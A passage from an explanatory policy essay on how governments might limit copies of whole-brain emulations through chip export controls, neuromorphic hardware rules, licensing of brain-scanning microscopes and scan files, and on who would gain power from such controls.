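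Congress may also set federal standards. Kasanmascheff describes a House draft, the FRONTIER Act, that would create a national minimum and mostly let states enforce laws at least as protective. All of these laws aim to protect the public from dangerous models, and none limits the number of copies of a model or protects the copies.

### When copies need fewer chips

The power a government would gain from chip controls depends on how many chips one emulation needs. The table uses a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, the forecast for the end of 2026.

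| H100s per copy | Real-time copies within 12 million TPP | Copies on the world's chips | Chip power per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44,000, all synapses kept | none | 910 | 31 megawatts |
| 20,000, half the synapses pruned | none | 2,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 100, a distilled copy | 7 | 400,000 | 70 kilowatts |
| 15, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough | 50 | 2.7 million | 11 kilowatts |

If a single copy needs 20,000 chips, it requires a large data centre that draws as much electricity as about 12,000 American homes and would be very hard to hide. A government that allocated a million chips to emulation would allow 50 real-time copies and could check the number by counting chips.

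At 15 chips, one copy would fit in two ordinary AI servers. An inspector could not easily tell these from the huge number of servers running AI, and a law that exempted small-scale computing would not cover them. Chip controls could not then protect a single copy from a private owner who mistreated it. Someone with a stolen scan file would no longer need a large, visible site to enslave copies.

Chip controls could still limit large populations. A million copies at 15 chips each would take 15 million H100s, more than a third of the world's stock. A government could stop a company from building a workforce that large, or another country from building an army, long after it lost the ability to find individual copies.

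Any fixed limit on chips would also loosen as software improved. A million chips would support 50 copies if each copy needed 20,000 chips, but 10,000 copies if engineers reduced the requirement to 100. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the weaknesses of compute governance. To hold the number of copies steady, the government would have to lower the chip limit with each improvement, or limit the copies themselves and find a way to count them.

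### Brain-like hardware

Emulations might also run on neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain. Each chip has many simple processors that work only when a spike arrives. Each processor has a small memory beside it, which avoids most of the time and energy that ordinary chips spend fetching data from separate memory.

Neuromorphic computers were still research machines in 2026. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, has 1,152 chips and holds up to 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses, using at most 2.6 kilowatts. Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey in August 2025, with 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, using about 2 kilowatts. A human brain has 1,300 to 1,700 times as many synapses as either machine.

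Scaled up proportionally to one human brain, both designs would need about 1.5 million chips and 3.5 megawatts. That is a quarter of the power that 20,000 H100s draw, but a government would notice an order for 1.5 million specialised chips. The real numbers would probably be higher, because emulating a particular person would require more detailed models of neurons and synapses than these machines use. So for now, brain-like hardware would not make emulations harder to detect.

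It could do so if engineers fit a hundred times as many synapses on each chip. One copy would then need about 15,000 chips, and if each chip drew no more power than before, they would use about 35 kilowatts in total, less than many office buildings use. Export rules based on TPP might miss such chips, since they do little of the arithmetic that TPP measures. To cover them, BIS would have to adopt another measure, such as the number of synapses a chip can store and update in real time. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to review regularly which computing technologies they control, and chips like these would be an obvious reason to do so.

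More firms may control the supply of neuromorphic (brain-like) chips than of ordinary AI chips, because some neuromorphic chips use older manufacturing methods. SpiNNaker2, a design from Dresden and Manchester, uses a 22-nanometre process, several generations older than those used for the newest AI chips. More factories, in more countries, can make chips of that kind.

### Licensing microscopes and scan files

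A government could instead control the scanning. The table applies the four reasons for regulating chips to each of the inputs.

| Input | Detectable | Can suppliers withhold it? | Countable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 20,000 per copy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chips, 15 per copy | only large populations | yes | yes | yes |
| Electron microscopes | yes | yes | yes | yes, for the fastest |
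| Light microscopes | a whole plant, yes | partly | yes | no, except perhaps the lens |
| Scan file | no | not after a leak | no | one holder at first |

Scanning one brain a year would take thousands of microscopes and at least a thousand staff, so a plant would be about as conspicuous as a large data centre. Controlling the equipment also has some precedent. Since September 2024 BIS has required licences for certain scanning electron microscopes, but only those designed to image chips. The microscopes that neuroscientists use for brain tissue would need a new control category.

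Governments could also regulate scanning itself. Scanning a living person would kill them, so the laws on homicide and assisted dying already apply. Scanning someone who has died would come under the rules on donated bodies and tissue. A health ministry could license scanning centres much as it licenses transplant centres, which might be easier than tracking light microscopes assembled from common parts.

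Whichever method a government chose, the timing would matter more than the details. If it banned scanning before anyone had scanned a human brain, there would be no emulated people. If it acted after ten scans, there would be ten templates, but the number of copies would keep growing with the supply of chips. If the stock of chips grew as forecast, the average number of copies per scanned person would rise from 200 at the end of 2026 to 500 a year later.

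A late ban would also enrich the owners of existing templates by protecting them from competition with newly scanned people while it lasted. Owners might well support such a ban and describe it, accurately, as protecting people from a deadly procedure.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a US export control category for the closest existing equivalent of a scan file, the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category, as Holland & Knight explains. The old rule probably would not have covered a scan file anyway, because the category applied to models above a training threshold.

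European data protection law would not fill this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation protects living people and leaves the data of the dead to national law. A living person's medical images have strong protection, but a brain scan that killed the person might have very little, unless a court decided that the running emulation was a living person with rights over the scan data.

### Who would hold the power

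Chip controls would give power to the governments that issue licences and the companies that already have chips. The November rule, for example, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if they meet reporting conditions. If emulations existed, an American firm could run them in Singapore under that exemption, while a local firm would have to apply to BIS for a licence. Copies of citizens of a country with few chips might be able to run only abroad, under foreign law.

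Restrictions could also make chip owners richer. An international register of chips would let the members of a cartel see who was cheating, and a legal limit on the total would make the cartel unnecessary. A government could auction permits to run copies and collect much of the rent, which was $90 billion a year in the earlier example with a million copies. It could use the money to compensate people who had lost their jobs to emulations.

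Chip makers have some influence over the rules. Eastland reports that Nvidia, with White House support, led lobbying in 2025 to remove the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips. Nvidia's tracking software also gives it information that governments want, so they may come to depend on the company for enforcement.

Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of compute governance and recommend legal and procedural safeguards for every control. With emulations, those safeguards would have to cover the emulations themselves as well as the companies. The policies they discuss include hardware that an authority can restrict remotely. Restricting an AI model this way would interrupt a service, but restricting a data centre full of emulations would stop the people inside, who would lose anything they had learned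 since their last backup.

Export rules also change often. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, abandoned it four months later, relaxed its policy on certain chips for China in January 2026 and tightened the rules on remote access that November. The latest change gives overseas data centres that already provided large amounts of computing to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. If one of those companies were running an emulated person there, that person's future would depend on the data centre's application.
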